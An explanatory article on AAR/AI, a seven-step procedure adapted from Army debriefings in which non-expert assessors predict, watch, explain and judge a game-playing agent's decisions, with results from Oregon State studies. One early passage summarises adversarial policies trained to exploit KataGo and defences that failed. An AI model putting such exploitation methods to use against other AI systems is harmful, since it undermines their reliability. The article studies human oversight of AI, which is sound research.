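# After-action review for AI: how non-experts assess a game-playing agent

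## The game, the agent and the people who judge it

After-action review for AI (AAR/AI) is a procedure for judging an artificial agent one decision at a time. An agent is a program that makes a series of decisions to reach a goal. The assessor, who usually knows the field in which the agent works but has never studied AI, predicts what the agent will do, watches what it does, explains why the agent did it and proposes changes. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the procedure from the US Army's debriefings after training exercises, and between 2020 and 2022 they tried it on an agent that plays a strategy game.

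The purpose, according to Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, is to help someone decide whether and in what circumstances to rely on an agent. In *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) take the user's side and ask whether you would let the agent make decisions on your behalf and, if not always, in what circumstances. Their hypothetical user, Pat, might be a test pilot deciding when a human should override an aircraft's AI, or a caregiver deciding when to follow an AI system's advice about a grandparent. Overall accuracy figures are of limited use to Pat, who has to choose in a particular case. Often there is no answer key either, because only Pat knows the local circumstances and several responses might turn out well.

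The obvious measure of a game-playing agent is its win rate, but this averages over whole games, in which good and bad decisions mix. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model playing the party game Werewolf may lose after a good decision because its teammates blunder later, or win after a poor one because its opponents do. A win rate also depends on who the opponents were. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays above human level. They won more than 97% of games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well, and human experts could learn the method and use it without help. KataGo's record against ordinary players could not have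 revealed this weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held against newly trained opponents.

So somebody has to look at the decisions themselves, and the Oregon State studies test whether a lay assessor can do it. "Lay" here means inexperienced with AI, not with the game. For their experiment, Khanna and colleagues required at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games, enough to tell a sensible move from a foolish one, and excluded anyone who had taken a class in AI or machine learning. The earlier studies required only that students be "familiar" with such games. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) acknowledge a threat to validity because only 46% of the participants in the first study had played for ten hours or more.

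### Tug of War

In a real-time strategy game, players act at the same time, gathering resources, spending them on buildings and troops, and sending the troops against an opponent. StarCraft II is a popular example, and its tools let researchers build their own maps and connect their own agents. The Oregon State group used these tools to make a much simpler game, Tug of War, in which players decide only what to buy and where to put it, and do not steer their troops.

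The map has two lanes, top and bottom, and each player has one base (a "nexus") in each lane. The agent under review, the Friendly AI, is on the left, and its opponent, the Enemy AI, is on the right. A game lasts at most 40 rounds of 30 seconds. Both players choose their purchases at a decision point before each round, and neither sees the other's choice until both are final.

A player starts with 150 minerals, the game's money, and receives 100 more every round. One use for them is a pylon, which adds 75 minerals to the income of each later round. A player can own three pylons at most, and each costs more than the last. The other use is a production building, which turns out one unit of its type in every following round, so that a building from round 10 could yield thirty units by round 40. In any one round a player can build in only one of the lanes. The three types of unit beat one another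 in a circle:

| Unit | Price of its building | Health | Attack | Effective against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine | 50 minerals | Low | Small, quick shots | Immortals |
| Baneling | 75 minerals | Medium | Explodes on contact | Marines |
| Immortal | 200 minerals | High | Large, slow shots; heavy damage to bases | Banelings |

Once on the map, units march down their lane towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. They never change lanes, so events in one lane don't affect troops in the other. Damage to a base is permanent. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases are standing after 40 rounds, the player with the lowest-health base loses.

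Most of the strategic difficulty is in managing money. As *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) describes, a player who saves for a pylon will be richer later but has fewer troops now and may be vulnerable. The only hidden information is how much the opponent has saved. A player could in principle work this out from the opponent's past income and purchases, though hardly at the speed of play, and would still have to guess whether the opponent will spend the savings on a pylon or on a sudden mass of troops in one lane. Chance also slightly affects the fighting. The number of options grows quickly as a player saves more minerals. Leaving pylons aside, a player with 150 minerals has 13 possible purchases, including buying nothing, while a player with 1,000 has 715.

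### How the agent chooses

The agent receives a numerical snapshot of the game only at each decision point. The snapshot includes the round, the health of all four bases, the agent's unspent minerals, both players' buildings and pylons, and the count of each type of troop in each quarter of each lane. It omits the exact position and health of individual units. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happens next.

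1. The *action ranker* scores every purchase the agent can afford, and the agent keeps the best 20. It does the same from the enemy's side and keeps 10.
2. For each of the 200 resulting pairs of purchases, the *transition model* predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later. From each predicted state the agent ranks and predicts once more, this time with 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the enemy's. At full width that gives 3,000 possible states two rounds, or one minute, ahead.
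3. The *leaf evaluator* estimates the agent's chance of winning from each of those 3,000 states. Searching on to the end of the game would take far too long, so this estimate stands in for everything that might happen later.
4. A rule known as *minimax* carries the estimates back to the present and picks a purchase.

The whole branching structure is the search tree. The current state is its root, and the states at the far end are its leaves.

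Minimax rests on the assumption that the enemy will do whatever hurts most. For each of its own purchases the agent considers the enemy's possible purchases and takes the lowest resulting value. It then chooses the purchase whose lowest value is highest. Write *s* for a state, *a* for the agent's purchase, *b* for the enemy's, and *T(s, a, b)* for the state that the transition model predicts. The value of any state that is not a leaf is then

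*V(s)* = max over *a* of [ min over *b* of *V(T(s, a, b))* ],

and for a leaf *V* is simply the leaf evaluator's estimate. The calculation treats the enemy as though it could see the agent's purchase before answering. In the real game both choose at once, so minimax is a little more pessimistic than the rules require.

One neural network both ranks actions and evaluates leaves, and a second serves as the transition model. The first learned by reinforcement learning, playing many games against earlier versions from the same training process and adjusting itself according to a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training continued until it won a high share of games or the computing budget ran out. Lam, Lin and colleagues report two days of training, while Khanna and colleagues report about three days on a consumer desktop machine. The transition model learned separately, from records of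 games, to predict the next snapshot from the current one and the two purchases. Neither network changes while the agent plays. The agent's developers thought it "likely better than most humans with some game experience", though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

The Tug of War agent's design resembles that of AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by searching a game tree. AlphaZero uses the exact rules of its games, so it can compute exactly what the board will look like after a move. The Tug of War agent instead predicts the result of a purchase with a learned model, and the prediction can be a state that the rules forbid.

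Lam, Lin and colleagues conclude that any poor play must come from errors in the learned parts, because the search would play perfectly if it had perfect knowledge. This is slightly too strong. When two players choose simultaneously among units that beat one another in a circle, the best policy may be to vary purchases unpredictably, which minimax as used here never does. Their argument still leads to sound practical advice. It is enough for an assessor to check whether a single prediction or estimate can be right, without understanding how 3,000 estimates combine into one choice.

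### What the assessor sees

The display that accompanies the review shows part of the search tree. In the version Khanna and colleagues used, a miniature game map at the left shows the current state. To its right are a purchase by the agent (in blue), a purchase by the enemy (in orange) and the state the agent predicts will result, followed by a second pair of purchases and a second predicted state. The display includes only 5 of the agent's 20 candidate purchases, which are the best two, the middle one and the worst two by the agent's ranking. The earlier studies showed the top four or five instead. Both versions do not show most of the tree, so assessors could not report errors there.

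Each line of play comes with an estimate of the agent's chance of winning, calculated from the probabilities of eight possible outcomes. Any of the four bases can decide the game, either by being destroyed or by having the lowest health after round 40. The leaf evaluator gives each outcome a probability, and the eight add up to 100%. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the enemy's top base is destroyed, 10% that its bottom base is destroyed, and 8% and 4% that one or the other has the lowest health after round 40. The agent's chance of winning is then 82%, and the remaining 18% is divided among the same four outcomes for its own two bases. The breakdown lets an assessor see how the agent is supposed to win as well as how likely that is. For example, an estimate that relies on destroying the enemy's bottom base looks odd if the agent has no troops in the bottom lane.

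A display like this, which includes predicted future states, is a *model-based explanation*. Many agents are model-free, meaning they compute a value for each possible action and take the highest without predicting any future state. They can offer at most a *model-free explanation*, a list of actions with a number attached to each, which Dodge and colleagues call a "search stump". To compare the two kinds of explanation, they used the same model-based agent for both and, for one group of assessors, hid everything in its tree below the first row of actions. Both groups therefore judged identical decisions, which would have been very hard to arrange with two separately trained agents.

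### Failures and faults

The word "mistake" can mean two different things for such an agent, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent looks one round ahead and chooses between two purchases, A and B, and the enemy has two possible replies to each. After A, the agent's true chance of winning is 0.90 or 0.40, depending on the enemy's reply. After B, it is 0.70 or 0.60. Minimax compares the lower number in each pair, 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, and picks B. Now suppose the leaf evaluator misjudges one leaf.

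| Leaf evaluator's output | Leaves under A | Leaves under B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.40 misjudged as 0.95 | 0.90, **0.95** | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.70 misjudged as 0.95 | 0.90, 0.40 | **0.95**, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |

In the second row, the error changes the decision. The agent buys A, which allows a reply that leaves the agent a 40% chance of winning. The estimate in the third row is also badly wrong, but minimax ignores the higher number in each pair, so the agent still buys B and someone watching the game would not notice the error.

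Khanna and colleagues call the bad decision a *failure* and the bad reasoning a *fault*, or bug. A failure is a decision that the user can see and that falls short of that user's own standard. It remains a failure even if the agent recovers and wins, as it well might after buying A if the enemy misses the damaging reply. A fault is an error in the agent's reasoning, which the explanation ideally reveals. Localizing a fault means finding the part of the explanation where it shows.

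The terms come from software engineering, which usually distinguishes faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as an incorrect internal state, and a failure as incorrect external behaviour. They stress that many errors never cause a failure. In their scheme, the misjudged 0.95 would be an error, and the fault would lie somewhere in the network's training or weights. Khanna and colleagues treat faults and errors as one category, which is reasonable because an assessor with no training in AI can see a wrong number on the display but not what is wrong inside the network.

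People can also be more certain about faults than about failures. Two experienced players may disagree about whether saving for a pylon was wise, but not about whether a base may regain health, because the rules forbid it. Khanna and colleagues relied on this difference when they chose the ten test faults for their experiment, starting from cases where the agent's output was objectively wrong.

Such cases are not rare. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) examined a version of the agent that won 80% to 90% of its games against various model-free opponents. They searched all the trees from one game it lost for predictions that broke the rules. Of 103,520 predicted state transitions, 26,540 had the enemy's top base gaining health. Another 663 predicted states contained an immortal although nobody had put up a building that could produce it. One lost game is not a fair sample,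 and the count does not show how many of these errors changed a purchase. Many may have been as harmless as the one in the table's last row. Still, nobody could have told from a win rate of 80% or more that about a quarter of the agent's predictions in a game could contain the same elementary error.

The win rate may even have contributed to the error. Lam, Lin and colleagues had found the same error in an earlier case study, in positions where the agent's own base was close to destruction. They point out that the agent seldom met such positions late in training because by then it was usually winning. If they are right, the agent's forecasts are least reliable when it is about to lose, which is also when an assessor would most want to know whether to take over. Their study relied on five people who had built the agent or its software. Alan Fern, who led the project, says in Oregon State University's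 *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021) that the display also lets people who are not AI experts spot violations of common sense like this one.

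## From the Army's debriefing to a seven-step review of an agent

The Oregon State group began with explanations and later turned to a procedure. It hoped that people who could see some of an agent's reasoning would be able to judge the agent, but two early studies revealed many other obstacles.

### StarCraft and Four Towers

For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues showed a 16-minute recording of a StarCraft II game to 20 students who knew the game but did not study computer science. They told the students that an AI controlled one of the players. Both players were in fact human professionals, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough. The students worked in pairs and wrote down every decision they thought critical to the outcome. They could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus.

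The study uses information foraging theory, which treats a person looking for information as a predator looking for prey. The person follows cues and weighs the effort each path takes against the value of what is probably at the end of it. In StarCraft the paths are short, but there are far too many of them. Professionals make hundreds of moves a minute, and any move can create something new to inspect or make the viewer's knowledge out of date. So the students missed events that mattered to them. One said of a building that gives a player access to a powerful unit, "I didn't even notice he was making an ultralisk den." Three pairs hardly used the time controls and missed a great deal. Another pair rewound so often that it needed 61 minutes for the 16-minute game.

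The pairs also disagreed about what was worth noticing. Two of them listed eight decisions to expand to a new base as critical, and two others listed none. Of the 202 questions that students asked each other, 148 were about what was happening and only 21 were about why a player had or had not done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, but the proportions were similar among the other eight pairs. It is hard to ask whether a player had good reasons for an action while still working out what happened.

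For its next experiment the group therefore built a game in which it was hard to miss anything. In Four Towers, which Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point it attacks one object. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its friends. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, worked through 14 of its decisions under one of four conditions:

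- *Control*: no explanation.
- *Saliency*: heat maps showing which objects most affected the agent's estimates. The software computed them by altering one object at a time and measuring how far the estimate moved.
- *Rewards*: bars that split the score the agent expected from each action into six kinds of gain and loss, such as damage to an enemy fort.
- *Everything*: both the heat maps and the bars.

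Before each decision, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. Then they saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received. At the end they described the agent's method in their own words, and the researchers graded the descriptions against four principles the agent's designers intended it to follow, such as attacking foes rather than friends.

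No explanation was clearly best. Only the Everything group wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. But at three of the 14 decisions, the Everything group made the worst predictions and the control group, which had no explanation to read, made the best. At two other decisions, no group predicted better than random guessing among the four quadrants. People who saw the reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only the heat maps.

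Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved with practice, but everyone met the same decisions in the same order, so harder decisions later on may have hidden any improvement. A more telling result is that only eight of the 124 participants showed that they understood a fault in the agent's estimates. During training the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still included penalties for doing so, although it no longer did. All eight participants had seen the reward bars, so the explanation probably helped, but most of the people who saw the same bars did not work out the fault.

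### Inventing a method as well as an understanding

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes two lessons the group drew. The first was that people might struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model of its own world. This led to the Tug of War agent, whose search tree contains explicit forecasts. The second was that participants had two tasks at once. They had to work out how the agent reasoned and invent a method for doing so, including where to look, in what order, and what to do with the result. An explanation helps only with the first task. The team thought people would have more energy left for understanding the agent if somebody supplied the method.

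This diagnosis is plausible, but nobody measured how much effort participants put into inventing a method. The retrospective also simplifies the history by placing the realisation after a 22-person comparison of model-based and model-free explanations, although those 22 people were already answering the AAR/AI questions. Participants in Four Towers already had some structure too, since at every decision they made a prediction, gave a reason and reported any misbehaviour they noticed. AAR/AI added a fixed sequence in which participants reviewed what the agent did, explained it and proposed something better.

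Fern told Oregon State University that good tools for looking inside an AI system are "only part of the story". The later controlled experiment supports the idea that people also need a method.

### The Army's review

Organisations already have methods for judging people, so Mai and colleagues looked for one to adapt. They wanted a method that was logically structured, well established and usable during a task as well as at its end. The after-action review fitted these criteria better than the other methods they considered, which included post-project appraisal.

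The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s, chiefly to give soldiers feedback after training exercises. The leader of the review prepares by collecting data on the exercise, using cards to log observations. The session opens with the rules and training objectives, then covers the commander's mission and intent (what was supposed to happen) and, where appropriate, the opposing commander's intent. After a reminder of the relevant doctrine and tactics, the group establishes what happened before discussing why it happened and how to improve. Force protection can come up at any point, and the session ends with closing comments.

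The leader asks questions throughout instead of delivering a verdict. Soldiers in different places saw different things, so the leader asks for as many of their perspectives as possible. The group has to agree on a single account of events before it discusses anyone's shortcomings. It finishes by making a plan for future training.

Hospitals, transport services and fire crews have adopted after-action review, and the military has developed software to support it. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) cites work on after-action review in military simulations from as early as 1994, and a 2004 manual for a system used to train infantry in virtual environments. Some researchers had also extended the method to teams of people and unmanned vehicles. But according to Dodge and colleagues, the closest such work dealt with the technology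 needed for a review, not the review process itself.

AAR/AI descends from the Army's review by way of medicine. In 2013 Sawyer and Deering published a version for debriefing after simulations in healthcare, with the steps arranged to spell DEBRIEF:

- **D**efine the rules
- **E**xplain the objectives
- **B**enchmark performance
- **R**eview what was supposed to happen
- **I**dentify what happened
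- **E**xamine why
- **F**ormalize learning

Sawyer and Deering also recommended spending a quarter of the time on the opening, half on the discussion and a quarter on the close. The first AAR/AI study kept close to this, with about 30 minutes for the tutorial, 50 for the review and 25 for a final questionnaire.

### Evidence from people reviewing themselves

The best evidence that after-action reviews work is a meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur. Dodge and colleagues report its overall result as a moderate practical effect. Khanna and colleagues, in interpreting their own results, define a medium effect as a gap of 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations between the averages of two groups. Keiser and Arthur also examined what makes a review more or less effective. This is relevant to AAR/AI, which changed several features of the review at once, but the Oregon State papers cite only the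 meta-analysis's overall result. The researchers took the steps from DEBRIEF without evidence about which ones make a review effective.

A deeper reason for caution is that people in an Army review discuss their own actions. A platoon leader who sent soldiers round the left side of a hill can usually remember why, and can correct others who misunderstand the decision. The same people will also carry out the next exercise, and the review has succeeded if they do it better.

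None of this holds for someone judging a machine. The assessor took no part in the agent's decision and knows only what the display shows about its reasons. The agent does not join the discussion or learn from it, so the review succeeds if the assessor judges the agent more accurately. The assessor also gets weaker feedback. A unit that draws the wrong lesson may well find out in its next exercise, but an assessor can misread the agent for the rest of the game. A method could therefore be excellent for improving one's own performance without helping at all in judging somebody else's. The 61 studies made the after-action review reasonable to try on AI, but they could not show that it would work there.

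### The seven steps

Mai and colleagues set out the procedure as follows, with the questions they used in the first study.

1. **Define the rules.** "How are we going to do this evaluation?" The facilitator answers this in a tutorial, which also introduces the game and the display.
2. **Explain the agent's objectives.** The facilitator answers this question too: "What is the AI's objective or objectives for this situation?"
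3. **Review what was supposed to happen.** The facilitator asks, "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?", and the assessor makes a prediction.
4. **Identify what happened.** The assessor watches the three rounds. "Could you briefly explain what actually happened in these past three rounds?" is the next question.
5. **Examine why it happened.** "Why do you think the rounds happened the way they did?" The assessor answers, then notes on an index card anything good, bad or interesting. Only now does the facilitator hand over the agent's explanation, with the request to "think aloud about why the Friendly AI did the things it did".
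6. **Formalize learning from this decision.** "Would you allow the AI to make these decisions on your behalf?" The facilitator also asks "What changes would you make in the decisions made by the AI", with the aim of improving it. A last question repeats the one about permission, but for "this category of decisions".
7. **Formalize learning overall.** After the last decision, the assessor completes a questionnaire on what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

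The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6, the inner loop, until the game ends. The seven steps do not match the seven letters of DEBRIEF one to one. AAR/AI splits the formalizing of lessons into two steps and has no separate step for benchmarking performance. This is understandable, since Tug of War has no official standard for a good purchase. Assessors instead apply their own standard when they answer the questions about what to permit and what to change.

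#### Why the prediction comes first

Prediction comes first to keep the assessor active. In their retrospective, Dodge and colleagues explain that they wanted people to second-guess the agent and not "passively go along with whatever the agent did". A written prediction also guards against hindsight, because once a purchase has appeared on the screen, it is easy to think of a reason for it and feel that one saw it coming. But the group never isolated the effect of predicting, even in the controlled experiment, where the participants without AAR/AI made predictions too.

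The question in step 3 is ambiguous. "What do you think should happen" can mean "what do you expect?" or "what would be right?", and the answers differ whenever the assessor expects the agent to blunder. In an Army review, the commander's plan defines what should happen. The agent has not announced a plan, so the assessor has to supply the expectation, and one assessor may predict the agent's move while another describes the right one. Most answers in the first study concerned what could happen, but some were about how to play well. The controlled experiment removed the ambiguity by asking what the agent would do.

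#### Why the explanation comes late

An assessor who saw the search tree first would probably repeat it when asked for a reason. By answering first, the assessor commits to a hypothesis that the tree can then contradict. Mai and colleagues regard the tree as the agent's theory of how the game could unfold, and they see the assessor's task as testing it. In the inner loop, the assessor therefore checks their guess about the agent's reasons against the tree, then checks both the guess and the tree's forecasts against the next round of play.

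The proposed mechanism is *self-explanation*, educational psychologists' term for putting the reasons for something into one's own words rather than getting them from someone else. Khanna and colleagues cite research linking it to acquiring knowledge, including a study by Chi and colleagues in which students who relied heavily on worked examples learned less, apparently because they did not explain the examples to themselves. Learners may self-explain spontaneously or when prompted, and the questions in steps 4 to 6 are such prompts. For instance, one participant suggested that the agent was saving minerals to buy immortals later and do great damage to a base.

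The participant's explanation in that example is fluent but may be false. A student who explains a physics problem to herself can compare her answer with the textbook's, but an assessor can check only against part of a search tree, which extends no more than two rounds ahead. Self-explanation could therefore leave people firmly believing in a plan that the agent never had. The Oregon State studies recorded what people said and wrote in answer to the prompts, but none varied the amount of self-explanation to see whether it improved people's judgement. Self-explanation remains a reasonable conjecture about why the procedure works.

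#### The index cards

The cards have a different origin. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied 16 professional commentators, known as shoutcasters, in ten StarCraft II tournament games. Shoutcasters have to work out what a player is doing, judge it and explain it in real time to an audience that cannot ask questions. To classify their 1,024 explanations, the researchers started with an existing list of questions people ask about AI systems, such as "what?" and "why?", but had to add a category for judgements of quality. Mai and colleagues later took the headings "good", "bad" and "interesting" from the way shoutcasters had marked the moves of AlphaStar, an AI program that plays StarCraft II.

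The third heading lets the assessor record a surprising move before deciding whether it was a mistake. The cards are written records, so the assessor has less to remember, and somebody else can compare the cards of several assessors or publish them with the agent as evidence of how people have tested it.

### From a team to one person

In the Army's review, a team talks together to spread knowledge among its members. AAR/AI is for one person who is trying to learn how an agent behaves and whether to rely on it. Dodge and colleagues attribute the differences between the two procedures to this change.

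The most serious loss is the other people, because a lone assessor has nobody to challenge a mistaken account. In a team, someone who was standing elsewhere can do that, and the leader makes sure it happens. To compensate, the assessor in AAR/AI answers several different questions about the same event, each meant to bring out a different view of it. This may well widen the assessor's thinking, but it can't supply a fact the assessor missed.

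The facilitator does less in AAR/AI than in the Army's version, where the leader asks leading questions and steers the group towards an agreed account. An AAR/AI facilitator explains the task, reads out the questions and keeps time. In the controlled experiment, the researchers would not tell participants whether the problems they found were real, reasoning that a programmer looking for bugs isn't told either. The role is limited enough that software took over most of it in the later studies.

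Finally, soldiers leave a review with a plan for doing better, while the assessor may propose changes to the agent but usually cannot make them. The assessor can still decide when to trust the agent. That is why, in the inner loop, the assessor says whether to permit a single decision and then whether to permit the whole category. Someone might accept this purchase and still not want the agent to handle money when a base is under attack.

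### One round through the inner loop

The following round is invented but follows the rules of Tug of War. For simplicity, the assessor reviews one round instead of three.

At decision point 12, the agent has 225 minerals and is ahead in the top lane. In the bottom lane, the enemy has four marine buildings to the agent's one baneling building, and the agent's base is down to 67% health. When asked what should happen next, the assessor predicts that the agent will build three baneling buildings in the bottom lane, which would cost exactly 225 minerals. The assessor bases this prediction on the hypothesis that the agent defends whichever lane is in danger, using the unit that beats the attackers.

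During the round, the agent puts four marine buildings in the top lane and nothing in the bottom. The assessor reports what happened. The prediction was wrong, which casts doubt on the hypothesis.

When asked why the agent acted this way, the assessor forms a new explanation, that the agent has given up the bottom lane and is trying to destroy the enemy's top base before its own bottom base falls. On the card, the assessor lists the extra pressure in the top lane under "good", the undefended base under "bad", and the decision to attack when defence looked urgent under "interesting".

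The facilitator now reveals the search tree, which lets the assessor check the new hypothesis. If the agent is racing, most of its estimated chance of winning should come from destroying the enemy's top base. The display shows a 70% chance of winning, but only 10 points of this come from destroying that base. Another 50 come from its having the lowest health after round 40, and the last 10 come from the enemy's bottom base. So the agent's estimate depends on a long game, in which its own weak bottom base must survive for another 28 rounds, rather than on a quick win.

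The assessor therefore checks the forecasts for the bottom base, which put its health at 60% after one round and 75% after two. Bases cannot regain health, so the assessor can confidently report this as a fault. It also suggests a third hypothesis, that the agent neglects the bottom lane because it underestimates the danger there. This is still a guess, because the agent might have made the same purchase with a correct forecast.

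Beside the agent's purchase, the same display shows the enemy building immortals in the top lane, but the enemy actually bought more marines in the bottom lane. This doesn't prove that the agent's reasoning was faulty, because minimax assumes the most damaging reply, not the most likely one. An assessor could easily misreport the mismatch as a failed prediction.

In step 6 the assessor decides not to let the agent make such decisions while one of its bases is under attack, and proposes banelings in the bottom lane instead. The loop then restarts at decision point 13, where the assessor predicts from the third hypothesis that the agent will neglect the bottom lane again. If the agent buys banelings there, the assessor will have to reconsider the hypothesis.

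### Three versions of the procedure

The Oregon State group ran the procedure differently in each of its three studies. Khanna and colleagues present this as a strength, since people can adapt the details of each step to their own field and purpose. The table compares the studies, but for the controlled experiment it describes only the participants who used AAR/AI.

| | First study | Second study | Controlled experiment |
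|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 11, one at a time | 22, up to five per session | 33, in sessions of up to seven |
| Delivery | Researcher asks aloud; explanation on paper | Written forms with time limits; explanation on screen | Questions and explanation on a web page; researcher on a video call |
| Decisions reviewed | Every third of 22, and the last | Seven | Two |
| Expectation | Open question about the next three rounds | Written prediction | Which lane the agent will build in, which units it will buy, and whether it will buy a pylon |
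| Explanation appears | After the assessor's own account of why | Apparently before the written account | After the assessor's own account of why |
| Notes | Index card: good, bad, interesting | The same three headings, on a form | A label of the assessor's choice for each problem |
| Lesson | Allow this? Change what? Allow this category? | Change what? | Change what? (for the decision and again for each problem) |

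Two of these changes affect how the results can be interpreted. In the second study, participants had two minutes with the explanation and then, it seems, four minutes to write down what had happened and why. Their accounts could therefore draw on the explanation from the start, which partly removed the need to commit to a guess before seeing the tree. A researcher read out a code to unlock each explanation, but this only kept people from moving on before everyone was ready.

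The purpose of the exercise also changed. After the first study, the inner loop no longer included the question of whether to let the agent decide for the assessor. Khanna and colleagues still open their paper with that question, but they asked participants to find problems. Finding faults is easier to score and surely helps with a decision about reliance, but it is not the same as making that decision. Someone might find many faults and still trust the agent too much, or refuse to use it because of a fault that never alters a purchase.

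Others have since adapted the steps further. *How Far Are We?* (2023), a study of generative AI in the teaching of software engineering, had students use them to assess the faults of ChatGPT. Its researchers drew on published guidelines for human-AI interaction to examine why the faults occurred, and they added an analysis of how the faults affected the students. The questions, order and delivery of AAR/AI have varied from one study to the next, although the researchers call it "a standardized AI assessment process". A good result for one version is some reason to try another, but each new version needs its own test.

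## The first study: eleven students thinking aloud

Mai and colleagues first tried the procedure with eleven students at Oregon State University. They wanted to learn what assessors need before building software for them, so they used a paper drawing of the search tree and had a researcher act as facilitator. The researcher sat with one student at a time and asked the questions. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers analysed what they said.

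### Eight stops in one game

The students watched a recording of a game with 22 decision points. Pilot sessions had shown that there would not be time to review them all, but the researchers wanted everyone to see a whole game develop, so they made eight stops, one at every third decision point and one at the last. With about 50 minutes for the review, students had five to seven minutes at each stop, and the researchers rarely had to hurry anyone.

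The agent apparently lost this game. At the last stop it estimated its chance of winning at 16%, and one student, after watching the end, blamed the defeat on poor investment in the top lane. The loss may have made the agent's decisions easier to criticise.

Each paper tree covered only the most recent decision. The current state was at the top, with the agent's four highest-rated purchases below it. Below the best of these were four possible enemy replies, then the predicted state, and then the same pattern for a second round. Every purchase was labelled with the agent's estimated chance of winning. At the last stop, for example, the four enemy replies had the values 0.16235, 0.49552, 0.53093 and 0.64604. Minimax takes the lowest, so 0.16235 was also the value of the agent's own purchase and of the current state. The numbers along this line of best play by both sides were green, and the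 others were blue.

The drawings of the game states showed only how many production buildings of each type the players had in each lane, not the troops on the map or the health of the bases. The students could see the troops and base health on the game screen, but not the agent's predictions about them.

### What the students talked about

The researchers sorted the students' remarks into categories that began with the questions people ask about software that reacts to its surroundings. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes a phone application that works out from its owner's location, movement and other clues whether the owner is free to talk. A user can ask why it reached its answer (*Why*), why it did not reach a different one (*Why Not*), when it would give a particular answer (*How To*), which details affect the answer (*Inputs*) and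 what other answers are possible (*Outputs*).

The Oregon State group had already adapted these categories to StarCraft in a study of professional commentators by Dodge and colleagues. There, *What* covered events and the state of the game, *What could happen* covered possibilities and forecasts, *How to* covered rules, tips and strategy, and *Judgement* covered how good an action was. In the AAR/AI study, *Inputs* are roughly the circumstances that led to a decision or event, and *Outputs* are the results. *Model* presumably covers how the agent gets from inputs to outputs.

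Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the material and then divided the rest. Their codes overlapped by 76.4%, a little below the 80% they considered good. The table gives the number of remarks in each category, with the questions shortened.

| Question | What | What could happen | How to | Judgement | Why did | Why didn't | Inputs | Model | Outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
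| What should happen? | 2 | **71** | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 122 |
| What happened? | 13 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 53 | 12 | **74** | 186 |
| Why did the rounds go that way? | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | **32** | 2 | 24 | 31 | 30 | 131 |
| Why did the agent do that? (with the tree) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 55 | 1 | **60** | 27 | 36 | 197 |
| What would you change? | 3 | 8 | **56** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 3 | 2 | 114 |

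Before watching the rounds, the students talked mostly about possibilities (71 of 122 remarks). Afterwards they described results and the circumstances behind them. When the facilitator asked what they would change, 56 of 114 remarks were about how to get a better result. Answers to the first "why" question were the most varied, and every category made up less than a quarter of the total.

Mai and colleagues count this variety as a strength of the procedure, because people who look at a problem from several angles may solve it better. In the longer 2021 report of the same study, Dodge and colleagues concede that the wording of the questions may explain some of the pattern, since someone asked what should happen will naturally talk about what could happen. They find it harder to explain in this way why more than a quarter of the remarks concerned circumstances when the facilitator had asked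 only what happened. Perhaps the students were connecting causes with effects.

Even if the wording explains most of the pattern, the questions did get the students to give reasons. The AAR/AI facilitator asked for them twice at every stop. Unprompted, the students in Penney and colleagues' StarCraft study seldom asked about reasons, and only 27 of the commentators' 1,024 explanations gave a reason for a player's action. The comparison is loose, since the commentators were talking in real time and Penney's students were asking questions rather than answering them. It also can't show whether the AAR/AI students would have thought of the same reasons without prompting.

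The table also gives a rough idea of what the paper tree added, because the students answered one "why" question before they saw it and another afterwards. The number of remarks rose from 131 to 197. Most of the increase was in circumstances (from 24 to 60) and reasons for actions (from 32 to 55). *Model* remarks fell slightly, from 31 to 27, which is surprising because the tree shows how the agent reasons. The students may have treated the tree as more information about the game. But the tree may not be responsible for all of the change, because the first question asked about the rounds and the second about the agent.

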